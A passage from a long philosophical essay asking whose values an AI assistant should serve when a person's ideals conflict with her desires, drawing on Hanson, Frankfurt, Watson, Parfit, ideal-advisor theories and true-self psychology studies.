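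Other commenters doubted that the master existed. One pointed out that we seem to be controlled by a collection of influences that made more sense in the environment where our ancestors evolved, not by an unconscious planner with coherent goals. Another complained that the model replaces one person with two smaller people and so explains nothing. These are fair objections to the model as psychology. They also count against the first answer, since an AI can't serve the master's goals if no part of the person has them.

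### Compromise or takeover

Wei Dai attributed the third answer to Hanson but said he didn't understand the reasons for it. Hanson explained in the comments that the master is slow and imprecise when it changes the slave's values, and the slave suffers because it can't foresee the changes. Both could gain if the slave held values closer to the master's, which would need less adjustment. But hypocrisy is often useful, and a person whose stated values matched her real priorities might find it harder to attract friends and allies.

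Suppose Ana's slave would give 20% and her master 2%, and each values the two uses of her money on the same logarithmic scale as before. An AI that weighted them equally would choose 11%, or $5,500. If it gave the master nine times as much weight, it would choose 3.8%, or $1,900. The model doesn't specify which weights the AI should use.

The AI could instead look for a deal that both parts would accept. The master already likes 2% best, so the AI could raise the gift only by offering the master something in return, perhaps by arranging for Ana's colleagues to hear about her donation. Hanson recommends something similar for himself. He considers professing honesty as his supreme ideal while admitting that he hopes it will impress people, and that he probably won't always be honest when the benefit of impressing them is low.

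Some of Hanson's readers wanted their ideals to win instead. In a comment on his list of conditions, one wrote that our ideals belong to the conscious mind, and that a selfish ape has trapped this mind in a body the mind doesn't control. This reader wanted to get rid of the ape's goals, keep its useful abilities, and have someone rewrite their brain. Hanson answered that we would do well to resolve our conflicts and end the "internal civil war". Another reader asked by whose standard this would be "well", since the losing side always wants a ceasefire.

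In the same exchange, Hanson said that he had little wish to replace humans with beings that better fit our present ideals. Another reader asked whether he would also refuse to replace himself with a creature who better lived up to his own ideals. That is close to the question Ana's friend asked her. Someone could easily answer differently about himself than about humanity. For example, he might gladly become more generous but object to a world without anyone like his lazy, charming brother.

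Wei Dai asked Hanson to suppose that the slave could take over completely before the master could react, either by building a powerful AI with values the slave had chosen or by modifying itself. Would the slave have an ethical obligation to respect the master's preferences? Hanson replied that neither part of a human mind can function without the other, so a takeover would require a complete redesign, and that he found it hard to have reliable opinions about such a large space of possibilities. His caution seems reasonable for a whole new mind, but Ana's pill would alter only one disposition, so she can't avoid the question in the same way.

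Alexander would let the conscious part win. He thinks that we should negotiate only with intelligent beings, and that the unconscious isn't one. Offering a tornado some empty villages to destroy wouldn't make it spare the others. He argues that the unconscious, like the tornado, has tendencies rather than preferences, and his button test was meant to show this. He still advises against suppressing every unconscious desire, but for practical reasons rather than out of fairness to the unconscious, just as foresters allow controlled burns to prevent larger fires.

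Ana's attachment to her money passed two of the three button tests, so it looks more like a preference than Alexander's argument allows. One of his readers also objected that the conscious mind gets its ethics from the unconscious. On this view, a person notices her own moral reactions, guesses at a principle that would explain them, and tries it out. If a philosopher then shows her that the principle has an awful implication, such as that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, happy one, she recoils and changes the principle. So her conscious ethics is an imperfect model of her intuitive judgements, and those judgements may be the better guide to what she believes.

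If this is true of Ana, 20% may be a poor guess at her own moral views, and her reluctance may be a sign of that. But the prospect of losing $9,000 could also explain her reluctance. Her assistant could ask her what a stranger on the same salary ought to give. If she thought 5% was plenty for the stranger, her 20% would look like a mistaken summary of what she believes. If she thought the stranger should give 20% but felt that her own 2% was somehow different, she would be applying a double standard, a kind of moral hypocrisy that *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* distinguishes from saying one thing and doing another. The reader admitted that people do sometimes stick to a principle against their intuitions, and in that case she would have good reason to.

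### Does an ideal's origin discredit it?

Suppose Hanson is right that people have generous ideals because such ideals helped their ancestors win allies. Ana knows nothing about this. When she thinks about her 20%, she thinks about poor families. Does the origin of her ideal make it any less her own?

In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss a similar question about sex. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but many people want sex and don't want children. Callard says she learns nothing about her own desires from the evolutionary explanation, because what she wants is so different. Hanson answers that it explains details that would otherwise seem arbitrary, such as whom people find attractive, and that knowing it can change how a person feels, at least a little. He gives medicine as another example.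 He believes medical care is largely a way for people to show that they care about each other, so when he is ill he tries to worry less about how soon he can see a doctor.

Callard seems right that the origin of a desire doesn't determine its object. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but a couple who use contraception aren't mistaken about what they want. An ideal that arose because it impressed people can still be about helping the poor. Hanson himself says that embracing a norm is often the best way to convince others we're sincere about it, because our real attitudes tend to show. His theory therefore gives us reason to expect many ideals to be sincere.

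The argument from origins would also rule out too much. The master in Wei Dai's model values status and power, and people often want money to get both. If Ana's ideal doesn't count because it came from pursuing status, then much of her attachment to the $9,000 probably doesn't count either, and her assistant has nothing left to serve.

A commenter on an online rationality forum invented a case to test the idea that our hidden motives are our real ones. He imagines discovering that many of his seemingly random actions were subtly aimed at invading Moldova, because aliens had put something like mind-control lasers in his brain. He can't detect this aim by introspection, and a future in which Moldova has been invaded seems no better to him. Surely, in an important sense, he doesn't care about invading Moldova. He then asks whether it would matter if the laser were outside his brain, perhaps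 in orbit.

Another participant asked what we should say if evolution had played the role of the aliens. The reply was that evolution was unlikely to produce such a specific plot, and that his hidden desires were probably for status and babies, mixed with his conscious ones. A third participant suggested that people might be moved only by a semi-random set of considerations. The inventor of the case agreed that this was partly true, but still felt no impulse to consult a brain scan and follow it over what seemed right to him.

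The case makes it hard to believe that whatever steers a person's behaviour is one of her values, so it counts against serving only Wei Dai's master. It doesn't count against Ana's fondness for her money, because she knows she likes holidays, and a future with more of them appeals to her. A supporter of the removal test can't treat her reluctance as an alien laser just because it conflicts with her ideal.

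Suppose instead that the aliens leave Ana's behaviour alone and aim the laser at her conscious mind, so that she sincerely believes that Moldova ought to be invaded. She says so when asked, and she would take a pill to overcome her reluctance to enlist. Few of us would want her assistant to help her on the grounds that she had always valued the invasion. So sincerity isn't enough to show what she values either, at least when something has bypassed her judgement so completely. Her friends' influence on her views about charity is much less like the laser, because they presumably gave her reasons that she could examine and reject.

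Hanson's audience effects raise a different doubt, about what Ana's ideal responds to now rather than where it came from. If she cared about giving only while other people were watching, we could fairly conclude that she cared mainly about the watchers. Anonymous gifts seem like a way to test this, but Hanson argues on the podcast that few people give anonymously and that most who do tell their friends. He adds that even a real attempt at secrecy might be a good way to get credit. If a secret gift has a 1% chance of being discovered but would then bring 100 times as much credit, it brings as much on average as a public one. This argument makes the theory hard to test, because if we should expect both public and secret gifts from someone who wants credit, neither kind is evidence that she does.

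Callard points out that norms often come in two versions. Two friends who promise to keep each other's secrets might mean that they won't tell, or only that they won't get caught. Ana's assistant could use this distinction to ask a better question about the pill: would she rather take one that made her give 20% while everyone believed she gave 2%, or one that left her giving 2% while everyone believed she gave 20%? She might pick the first because it was the respectable answer. But if she picked the second, her goal of giving 20% would look much more like a wish for a good reputation than a wish to help the poor.

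## Does a wish about one's own desires outrank the desires?

Suppose Ana sincerely picks the pill that would make her generous in secret, so her ideal isn't just a wish for a good reputation. She wants the money, but she also wants to want it less. Under the removal test, the second desire determines whether the first counts. This needs a justification, because both desires are hers in the sense that she has them.

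### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" gives a reason to think that a wish about one's desires outranks them. Frankfurt imagined an addict who hates his addiction. The man wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain, and he fights the craving but always loses. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, and Frankfurt called a wish of this kind a second-order volition. By forming it, the man identifies himself with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the craving, so when the craving wins, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own.

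Frankfurt compared the unwilling addict with two others. The willing addict is just as unable to resist, but he likes his craving and would try to bring it back if it faded. The "wanton" has the same conflict as the unwilling addict but doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions distinguish persons, so he didn't count a wanton as a person.

Some second-order desires are weaker than this. Frankfurt described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so he can understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. Ana wants her ideal to actually govern what she gives. On Frankfurt's account, her reluctance to part with the $9,000 is therefore a force outside her, and the revealing view seems to follow. But Ana differs from the addict, who struggles and loses, because she has hardly struggled.

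### Why stop at the second level?

Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order volition is only one more desire. If two desires conflict, a third desire that favours one of them has no special authority over the others. The addict could be as indifferent to the conflicts among his second-order desires as the wanton is to those among his first-order ones.

A defender of Frankfurt might say that the addict also endorses his second-order volition. But this endorsement is a third-order desire, which needs its own endorsement, and so on without end. Desires at different levels may also conflict. Ana may be tired of reproaching herself and wish that she cared less about becoming generous. If the highest-order desire always prevails, her values depend on how many times she has reflected on her desires, because this wish overrules her wish for the pill, at least until she forms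 a desire about the wish itself.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971. He wrote that a person can identify himself "decisively" with a desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels of desire, so that no further question arises. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because a person who can refuse to go beyond the second level could just as well have refused to go beyond the first.

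Watson's own proposal does not rank desires in levels. He distinguished what a person values from what motivates her. Her values are the considerations that, together with her beliefs, lead her to judge what is best to do. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. The player sees nothing good in doing this, so it isn't among his values, however strong the urge. His judgement is about hitting his opponent, not about his own desires, and if someone asks whether he really believes it, he can give reasons rather than appeal to a higher-order desire.

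This stops the regress of desires, but it supports the argument from self-modification less than it seems to. Ana differs from the squash player because she thinks that holidays are worth having and that her mother deserves a comfortable old age. She judges that the poor have a stronger claim on the $9,000. On Watson's account, what she would lose by giving more is still among her values, only ranked lower. According to step 4 of the argument, though, the conduct was no part of her values at all.

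It also isn't obvious why a person's judgements should represent her better than her desires do. Someone may still judge that idleness is sinful because his parents said so every day, yet feel that the judgement isn't really his own. In 1987 Watson called his earlier view too rationalistic, because people sometimes wholeheartedly do things that they don't think best, as Austin's diner may when he takes a second portion of ice cream.

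Frankfurt later tried to stop the regress another way. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) he compared examining one's desires to checking a sum. After two or three checks, a person may be confident that further checks would give the same answer, and it isn't arbitrary for her to stop there. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992) he added that a person is wholehearted about a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no tendency to change her attitude to it. Since satisfaction is the absence of such a tendency and not another desire, no higher desire has to endorse it.

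The regress does end there, but Michael Bratman pointed out that someone may have no tendency to change because she is exhausted or depressed. The comparison with arithmetic is also weak, since a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it. If Ana is confident that giving 20% really is best, she is making the kind of judgement Watson described. If she is confident only that her wish has stopped changing, we can still ask why a settled wish should count for more than a settled fondness for holidays.

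Wholeheartedness also can't settle which desires are a person's own when she lacks it. If Ana never doubts her ideal and only feels reluctant when she pays, she may be wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense. But if she sometimes wishes she didn't have the ideal, as she might when her car needs a new gearbox, she is ambivalent, and we can't determine from his later theory which side is hers. That result fits the creating view better than the revealing one.

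### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

Another possibility is that no part of a person's outlook always outranks the rest. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared our knowledge to a ship that sailors must repair at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Ana could likewise use her ideal to criticise her spending, and use her love of her family to criticise her ideal.

In "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed a similar view, that an action reflects on a person to the extent that its motives fit her overall personality. A motive fits well if it is deep (roughly, if it is strong and affects much of what she does and feels) and doesn't conflict with her other deep motives. She need not approve of it. They were explaining praise and blame, but we can extend the idea and say that a person's values are all her deep concerns, whether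 or not she endorses them.

The best case for this view is Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up among slave owners and believes he is helping to steal from a woman who never harmed him. He decides to report Jim and paddles off to do it. Two armed men hunting runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds he can't tell them the truth, so he says the man is white, and afterwards he thinks himself weak and wicked.

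Jonathan Bennett, in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), described Huck's dilemma over betraying Jim as a conflict between a bad morality and good sympathies. He thought Huck had reasons only for following his morality, and that sympathy moved him as a feeling. Arpaly gives Huck more credit because, during the journey, he has come to see that Jim hopes, worries and grieves as he does. She thinks this is a good reason not to betray Jim, even though Huck can't state it as a principle. She calls his action inverse akrasia because he does the right thing against his own judgement.

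Twain leaves it uncertain whether Huck would take a pill to remove his sympathy for Jim. Huck blames himself for lacking courage, but he also gives up trying to do right and resolves to do whatever is handiest. If he would take the pill, the removal test implies that his sympathy was never among his values. Restricting the test to the right kind of reason doesn't help, because Huck thinks his sympathy gives Jim's freedom too much weight compared with the owner's property. On Frankfurt's first theory, the sympathy would be a force outside him, and on Watson's theory, his values are those of the slave owners. A helper who served Huck's values in this sense would hand Jim over to the two men.

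The whole-self account avoids this result. Huck's friendship with Jim affects what he notices, what he fears and whom he lies to, whereas his official morality mostly makes him feel guilty. The account also doesn't imply that everyone values kindness. Bennett compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who regarded pity for his victims as a weakness to overcome, and did overcome it. Pity seems to have had little place among Himmler's values, and the removal test implies the same.

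But if every deep concern counts, some nasty ones may count too. *The Ethics of Alien Attitudes* discusses a professor who sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but whose hiring decisions show that she doesn't really believe it. She learns of her bias only from the evidence, as a stranger might. She then considers accepting it as a fact about herself. She reasons that since she can't get rid of it, she will be a better colleague and teacher to people with local degrees, so she may as well go on hiring them. Her colleagues are not persuaded. An assistant that gave weight to every settled disposition might reason the same way on her behalf.

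Murray (2017), in *Hijacking Reason*, suggests a way to tell the professor's bias from Huck's friendship. Unconscious attitudes often distort people's reasoning. For example, many people recommend white applicants for college over black ones, and then rate whatever qualification the white applicants have as more important. But Murray argues that a few unconscious attitudes are forms of caring. A person who cares about something associates herself with it, which makes her emotionally vulnerable to how it fares. These attachments also face some pressure to fit together. Huck suffers when Jim is in danger, but the professor may have no comparable attachment to local graduates.

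A concern can meet Murray's criterion even if neither the person nor we approve of it. Ana's concern for her mother would pass because she suffers if her mother does, but a vague dislike of seeing her own balance fall might not. Her concern for the poor would have to pass too. If news of a famine leaves her unmoved and she feels only embarrassment about her 2%, her ideal would be the weaker candidate. If both concerns pass, her assistant should give weight to both, though the account doesn't determine how to divide the $9,000 between them.

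### When the ideal condemns the attraction

Huck is an easy case to judge because hardly any modern reader shares his ideals. The philosopher Knobe (2011) discussed a more divisive case, that of Mark Pierpont, who had been a prominent figure in the Christian "ex-gay" movement while he struggled with his own attraction to men. One observer may think that his religion keeps him from being who he really is, while another may think that he is fundamentally a Christian and would betray himself by sleeping with a man. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes a reply from the writer Noah Millman, who bets that for Pierpont himself the real person is the one in conflict, and says that the desires and the repression "both come from him".

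An imaginary case can test the theories. Daniel is attracted to men, believes that God forbids him to act on the attraction, and would take a pill to end it. (Real attempts to change people's sexual orientation have a record of failure and harm.) The removal test excludes the attraction from his values. So does Frankfurt's 1971 theory, since Daniel rejects his attraction as the unwilling addict rejects his craving. On Frankfurt's later theory, the answer depends on whether Daniel is wholehearted. If he keeps wondering whether his church is right, neither the attraction nor the wish to end it yet has a better claim to represent him.

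On Watson's theory, the answer depends on whether Daniel sees anything good in what he desires. Watson contrasted a man who regards his sexual inclinations as the work of the devil with a celibate who thinks sex has value but a life of abstinence suits him better. If Daniel is like the first man, the attraction is not part of his values, but if he is like the celibate, he values what he gives up. The whole-self account counts both the faith and the attraction, since each probably affects whom he loves and how he imagines his future, so its conclusion is largely the same as Millman's.

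Many people who would say that the pill reveals the real Ana would not say that it reveals the real Daniel. A defender of the revealing view who shares this reaction needs to find a difference between the two cases other than that generosity is good and homophobia is bad, because the argument was meant to show what people value, not what they ought to value.

The defender can start by asking why Daniel would take the pill. Perhaps he fears losing his family or is tired of shame, and the restricted removal test excludes such reasons. We could ask whether he would rather have a pill that made his family and church accept him as he is. If so, his attraction still counts among his values, and we can conclude this without judging his ideal. The same question would probably settle many real cases.

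The defender can also correct Daniel's factual beliefs. If he thinks gay men are always lonely, his assistant can show him otherwise, just as Ana's can show her a charity's accounts. But nobody can look up whether God forbids something. An assistant that counts a belief about what God forbids as an error takes a position on religion, even if not on morality. An ideal of this kind may not depend on religion, since a man who doesn't believe in God could still think he ought to marry a woman and raise children with her.

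We might also count only ideals that a person has had a chance to question, with access to other opinions and without threats. This rule doesn't depend on what the ideal is, and it would exclude one that a community had forced on a frightened boy. But suppose that Daniel left his church at 20, lived among people who thought it absurd, read its critics for five years, and went back. He would then have tested his ideal more strictly than Ana has tested hers.

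The defender then has no neutral conditions left to add. He can consistently accept that the attraction isn't among this Daniel's values, while holding that it may still matter greatly to Daniel's well-being and that nobody should pressure him to take a pill. But if he can't believe the attraction isn't one of Daniel's values, he has to either give up the removal test or add a rule that mistaken ideals don't count, which requires a moral theory to determine which ideals are mistaken.

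### Where observers find the true self

Psychologists have found that people's own morals affect who they think someone really is. In the first of three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second study replicated this finding and showed that the observers' own values influenced their judgements.

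The third study in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) closely resembled Daniel's case. Some participants read about a man who desired other men but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was wrong, while others read about a man who felt disgust at homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was acceptable. The researchers asked whether the man's belief was part of his true self. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was and the condemning belief wasn't, and conservatives tended to say the reverse. Neither group consistently identified the true self with reflection, which would have meant answering yes for both men, or with feeling, which would have meant answering no for both.

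The same paper describes a 2009 experiment by Knobe and Erica Roedder that comes very close to a trial of the removal test. In one story, loosely based on Huck's, a man in a racist society believes he ought to favour his own race, but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. He wishes he could stop feeling it. In the matching story, the man believes in equality, feels a pull towards discrimination, and wishes he could stop feeling that. Participants tended to say that the first man valued equality but that the second did not value discrimination. Both men would have removed the pull, so the participants weren't using the removal test.

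The belief in a good true self seems to be common. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues report it even among people with a low opinion of humanity (*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*). Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two of the 2014 studies in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. The review service PCI RR reports that no data existed until it had accepted their plan. Their *Reply to decision letter #372* quotes one comparison in which changes for the better scored an average of 68.4 as reflections of a person's true self, and changes for the worse scored 54.9. Morally neutral changes scored lower than either.

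*The Head, Heart, and Soul*, a recent article in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, tested how far such judgements depend on whether a desire comes from the gut or from careful thought. Its four experiments had 3,399 American participants. In the first, according to *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul*, 1,199 people considered a story in which their own or someone else's gut favoured an act and careful thought opposed it, or the other way round. Some of the acts were harmless, such as buying a sandwich, and others were "bad", such as stealing a sandwich, taking an illegal drug or recommending a harmful product.

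Participants rated how far the person authentically preferred to do the act, on a scale on which 4 meant no true preference.

| | Harmless act | "Bad" act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 3.94 | 2.95 |
| Oneself | 4.03 | 2.31 |

People doubted that anyone truly prefers to do wrong, and they doubted it more about themselves. It mattered much less whether gut feeling or careful thought favoured the act (3.44 against 3.18).

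When participants explained their answers, they usually appealed to the gut or the head, not to morality. But they tended to choose whichever opposed the bad act. When the gut favoured the bad act, an estimated 51% said the head revealed the person's true preference, and 15% said the gut. When the head favoured it, 46% said the gut and 15% the head. In a separate study, researchers asked 200 people what generally reveals someone's authentic preference in a moral decision. Only 11.5% chose "whatever is good or right", while 56% chose gut instinct. People seem largely unaware of how much their morals affect these judgements.

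These figures don't prove that anyone is biased, because most people really would rather not steal a sandwich, and they may know this better about themselves than about strangers. A further study in the supplement addresses this problem by using acts that divide people politically. In it, 409 adults read about characters torn over abortion, global warming, monogamy and patriotism. When a character's gut feeling favoured the liberal side, an estimated 88% of liberals and 57% of conservatives said that the character truly preferred that side. When it favoured the conservative side, 76% of conservatives and 50% of liberals said so. Both groups read the same descriptions, so they can't both have been right when they disagreed about a character.

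### What is left of the intuition

The experiments suggest that most of us, if we approve of generosity, would feel that the generous Ana was there all along, whatever the facts about her. That feeling gives the revealing view much of its appeal, but it is poor evidence about Ana. Her own conviction that she is really generous is poor evidence too, since people seem even less willing to see a bad preference as authentic when it would be their own.

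A defender can reply that the argument relies on Ana's own choice about the pill, not on what observers think, and that the participants who credited the racist with valuing equality went against his choice. Perhaps they were wrong, and a strict removal test would correct their judgment. This reply is fair, and it protects the argument from the experiments. But the defender must then apply the test just as strictly to Huck and Daniel, and can't cite our warm feelings about Ana as support for the argument.

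Another reply is that the observers have a sensible theory of human nature. In the article's fourth experiment, participants read about someone torn over abortion whose true self was "fundamentally good" or "fundamentally bad". They placed the person's preference closer to their own when the true self was good (on average 2.1 points away, compared with 2.75 when it was bad). So they were applying a belief that good people deep down want good things, and if most people are good deep down, that belief may serve them well. But it doesn't help in a dispute about what is good, because liberals and conservatives who share the theory draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who wants to know whether 20% or 2% is right for Ana has to decide what is good first. About a third of participants also said that even the person with a good true self had no authentic preference about abortion.

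The defender might instead locate each person's true self according to how she makes decisions. *True to which self* reports nine main studies and two pilots, with 3,264 participants, in which people were more satisfied with resisting temptation the more they relied on reason instead of feelings. If Ana is a reasoner, this favours her ideal without any outside moral judgement. But being satisfied with a choice doesn't show that it expresses one's values. The proposal would also give up the revealing view for everyone who trusts feelings more, and there may be many such people. *Deciding to be authentic*, which reports five experiments, proposes that people sometimes prefer intuition to deliberation because they associate intuition with authenticity.

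We can check our reaction to Ana by changing only her ideal. Suppose she believes she ought to give 20% of her income to a political party you despise, gives 2%, and would take a pill that would make her give the rest. If you would still say the pill reveals what she valued all along, your opinion probably rests on the structure of the case. If you start to wonder who has been influencing her, you should wonder the same about the Ana who gives to the poor.

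Her assistant should also be careful with the word "real". Kim, Christy and colleagues, in *Following one's true self and the sacredness of cultural values*, asked people how much money they would need to do things like kick a dog in the head, on a scale from 1 (nothing) to 8 (no amount would be enough). In their first study, the average was 6.17 when participants imagined being authentic and 5.91 when they imagined being rational. In two other studies, where each person answered under only one instruction, the difference disappeared. So if the assistant asks Ana what she would give if she were being reasonable, and then what the real Ana would give, the second figure may be higher only because she has heard both questions.

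## Whose approval counts, the self before the change or the self after?

Ana said "yes" to the pill before taking it, when she had never given away 20% of her income. A defender of the revealing view might prefer to ask her afterward. Suppose she takes the pill, gives away $10,000 over the next year, and tells her assistant that she is glad. She now knows what giving 20% is like, so her opinion seems to count for more than it did before.

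### Approval that comes with the pill

The pill would probably have made Ana glad whatever she had valued beforehand, because it weakened the fondness for the money that might have made her regret the change. She doesn't miss her holidays much because she no longer wants them much. A different pill could leave her gift at 2% and lower her ideal to match. She would be glad after taking that one too, and might wonder why she had been so hard on herself. So her gladness afterwards doesn't prove what she had valued all along, since she would be glad after taking either pill.

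Her approval is very weak evidence that the pill served her earlier values. Suppose we give the pill a 50% chance of serving what she valued beforehand. If it does, she has a 98% chance of being content a year later, and if it doesn't, a 95% chance. Finding her content then raises the probability that the pill served her earlier values from 50% to about 51%. Finding that she regretted it would lower the probability to about 29%.

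Richard Arneson described a starker case in "Desire Formation and Human Good" (2006). He imagines that he is married to Sam, loves his family and friends, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would wipe out these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These new desires are easy to satisfy, so he would get more of what he wanted over his lifetime. Most people would refuse the pill, although anyone who took it would be delighted. But if a good life is just one with as much satisfied desire as possible, he ought to take it, and the best pill would make people want whatever was already happening.

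John Rawls complained that such a theory turns people into "bare persons", ready to drop any attachment for more satisfaction. Brian Barry answered that we can think it good to satisfy the desires people have without thinking it good to manufacture desires that are easy to satisfy. Barry's version protects the marriage in Arneson's example, but it doesn't help much with Ana, because she already wants both to keep the money and to be generous before she takes the pill.

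A defender might say that people often neglect what they will want later. A 20-year-old smoker, for example, cares too little about the lungs he will have at 60. But he will want healthy lungs at 60 whether or not he gives up smoking. The new Ana's attitudes will exist only if the old Ana takes the pill, so by refusing it she wouldn't be neglecting anything she was going to want.

The problem also arises without pills. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She now likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others would call her laziness. Service would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value those changes. Harman denies that her future gladness is a good reason to join. She also describes parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. Whichever they choose,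 they will love the child who grows up and be glad that he is who he is. Their gladness would be reasonable either way and wouldn't be based on misleading evidence, but reasoning from it would prove both that they should choose the implant and that they shouldn't.

Harman examines a principle that might justify such reasoning. Roughly, if you can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, you should have it now, provided that you won't be in a worse position later to know the facts or judge what is valuable. Whether the principle applies to Ana depends on that condition, so we would need to know already whether the pill improves her judgement of how much the poor matter.

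Asking other people who have already changed has a similar drawback. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still choose rationally by relying on what mothers tell her. Harman also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist. People who had taken Ana's pill would be even less reliable if the pill itself produced their enthusiasm.

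### The young Russian and his wife

If approval afterwards is suspect, perhaps the earlier self's approval should decide. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years' time. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard her husband as only his "corrupted later self", but in middle age he asks for her consent.

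Parfit contrasts the Russian with a man who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. When the man begs for one, the friend can refuse because addiction clouds the man's judgement. That reason doesn't apply if nothing clouds the Russian's judgement at 50. Most of us think that people of sound mind can always release others from promises made to them. Similarly, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

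The wife may still feel that she can't be released from her promise, because she made it to the young man she loved, and he has in a sense ceased to exist. On Parfit's view, what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits. These can weaken by degrees, so it can make sense to describe one life as containing several successive selves.

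Beck (1989) replies in *Parfit and the Russians* that this way of speaking undermines the young man's plan. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, the estate belongs to him, and the young man had no right to sign it away. The wife has also had some twenty years to change, so she may not be the self who made the promise. If her husband has gone, her marriage vows have lapsed, and she is a widow whose consent has no legal force. Beck also points out that the husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, traits and projects, so he may still have some right to release her from the promise.

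The young Russian therefore seems to lack the authority he wants. If he and the middle-aged man are one person, that person can change his mind, and if they are two, the younger is giving away the elder's property. We might still want the wife to refuse the older man, but probably because the peasants need the land. If the young heir were instead a proud landlord who feared turning socialist and made his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, fewer of us would want her to hold him to it.

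### Advice from an ideal self

If neither the earlier nor the later Ana is a reliable judge, we might turn to a better-informed one. Several philosophers explain a person's good, or her reasons for acting, in terms of what an improved version of her would want. Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humankind. In 1979 Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he knew everything about himself and his circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids.

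Michael Smith has a similar theory of what people have reason to do, in which the ideal self advises the real self rather than setting an example. He uses Watson's case of a losing squash player who feels like hitting his opponent with the racket. A perfectly composed player would walk over and shake hands. But the real player might lash out if he went that close, so his ideal self would advise him to leave the court. Likewise, an ideal Ana might cheerfully give 20% but advise the real Ana to give 5%, because the real Ana would resent giving 20% and cancel everything by March.

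Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the ideal self may be a stranger. To take in all the relevant information, a person would need new abilities and a great many new experiences, which would change her personality. It's then unclear why Ana should care what the resulting person wants for her. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. The patterns probably aren't conscious, and it can't explain their appeal to him. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

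One reply is that we often take advice from strangers, such as doctors. But a doctor has authority because she is good at detecting illnesses, which exist whether or not she detects them. On these theories, something is good for Ana because her ideal self wants it, so there is no separate fact about her good for the ideal self to detect. Rosati herself offered a better repair in 1996, which was to count an ideal self's wishes only if the actual person would care about them when awake, calm and not overlooking anything obvious. The ideal self's authority then depends on what Ana, as she is now, would care about under those conditions.

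David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single adviser could compare all the lives open to a person. To know how good a life would be, the adviser may need to know what it is like from the inside. But an Amish woman who has never known another life experiences hers differently from someone who has sampled a dozen others, and the adviser can't have both the woman's innocence and the knowledge needed for the comparison. Perhaps the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel answers that she must then judge the lives from some standpoint of her own, and we have no obvious way to choose it. She might also see our ordinary lives as we see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

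These worries are less serious for a small comparison. Ana is choosing between living on $49,000 and living on $40,000, and plenty of people have done both. A supporter of ideal advisers can also accept that some lives are too different to compare. But a modest adviser, who is just Ana well rested and better informed about charities, may be as torn about the money as Ana is. An adviser with far more experience than Ana may give an answer that depends on how she acquired it. If she spent a month in a famine and then a month by the sea, she might end up with different priorities than if she had done so in the opposite order.

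Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the usual conditions for an ideal judgement, such as rational reflection, full information, freedom from pressure and plenty of time, are themselves preferences about preferences. Someone may feel, for example, that her true preferences emerge when she is emotional. If we require the ideal Ana to be calm, we may exclude her distress at a photograph, which makes 20% seem compelling. If we require her to imagine other people's suffering vividly, we will probably raise her figure. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, so even a condition that Ana favours may not settle the matter.

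We could let Ana choose the conditions, but she may be as undecided about them as she is about the money. Letting an idealised Ana choose them starts a regress like the one that troubled Frankfurt. Her endorsement of the process that produced her isn't enough either, because it is still approval after the change, though from an imaginary self. Carlsmith notes that someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

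### Approving each step but not the end

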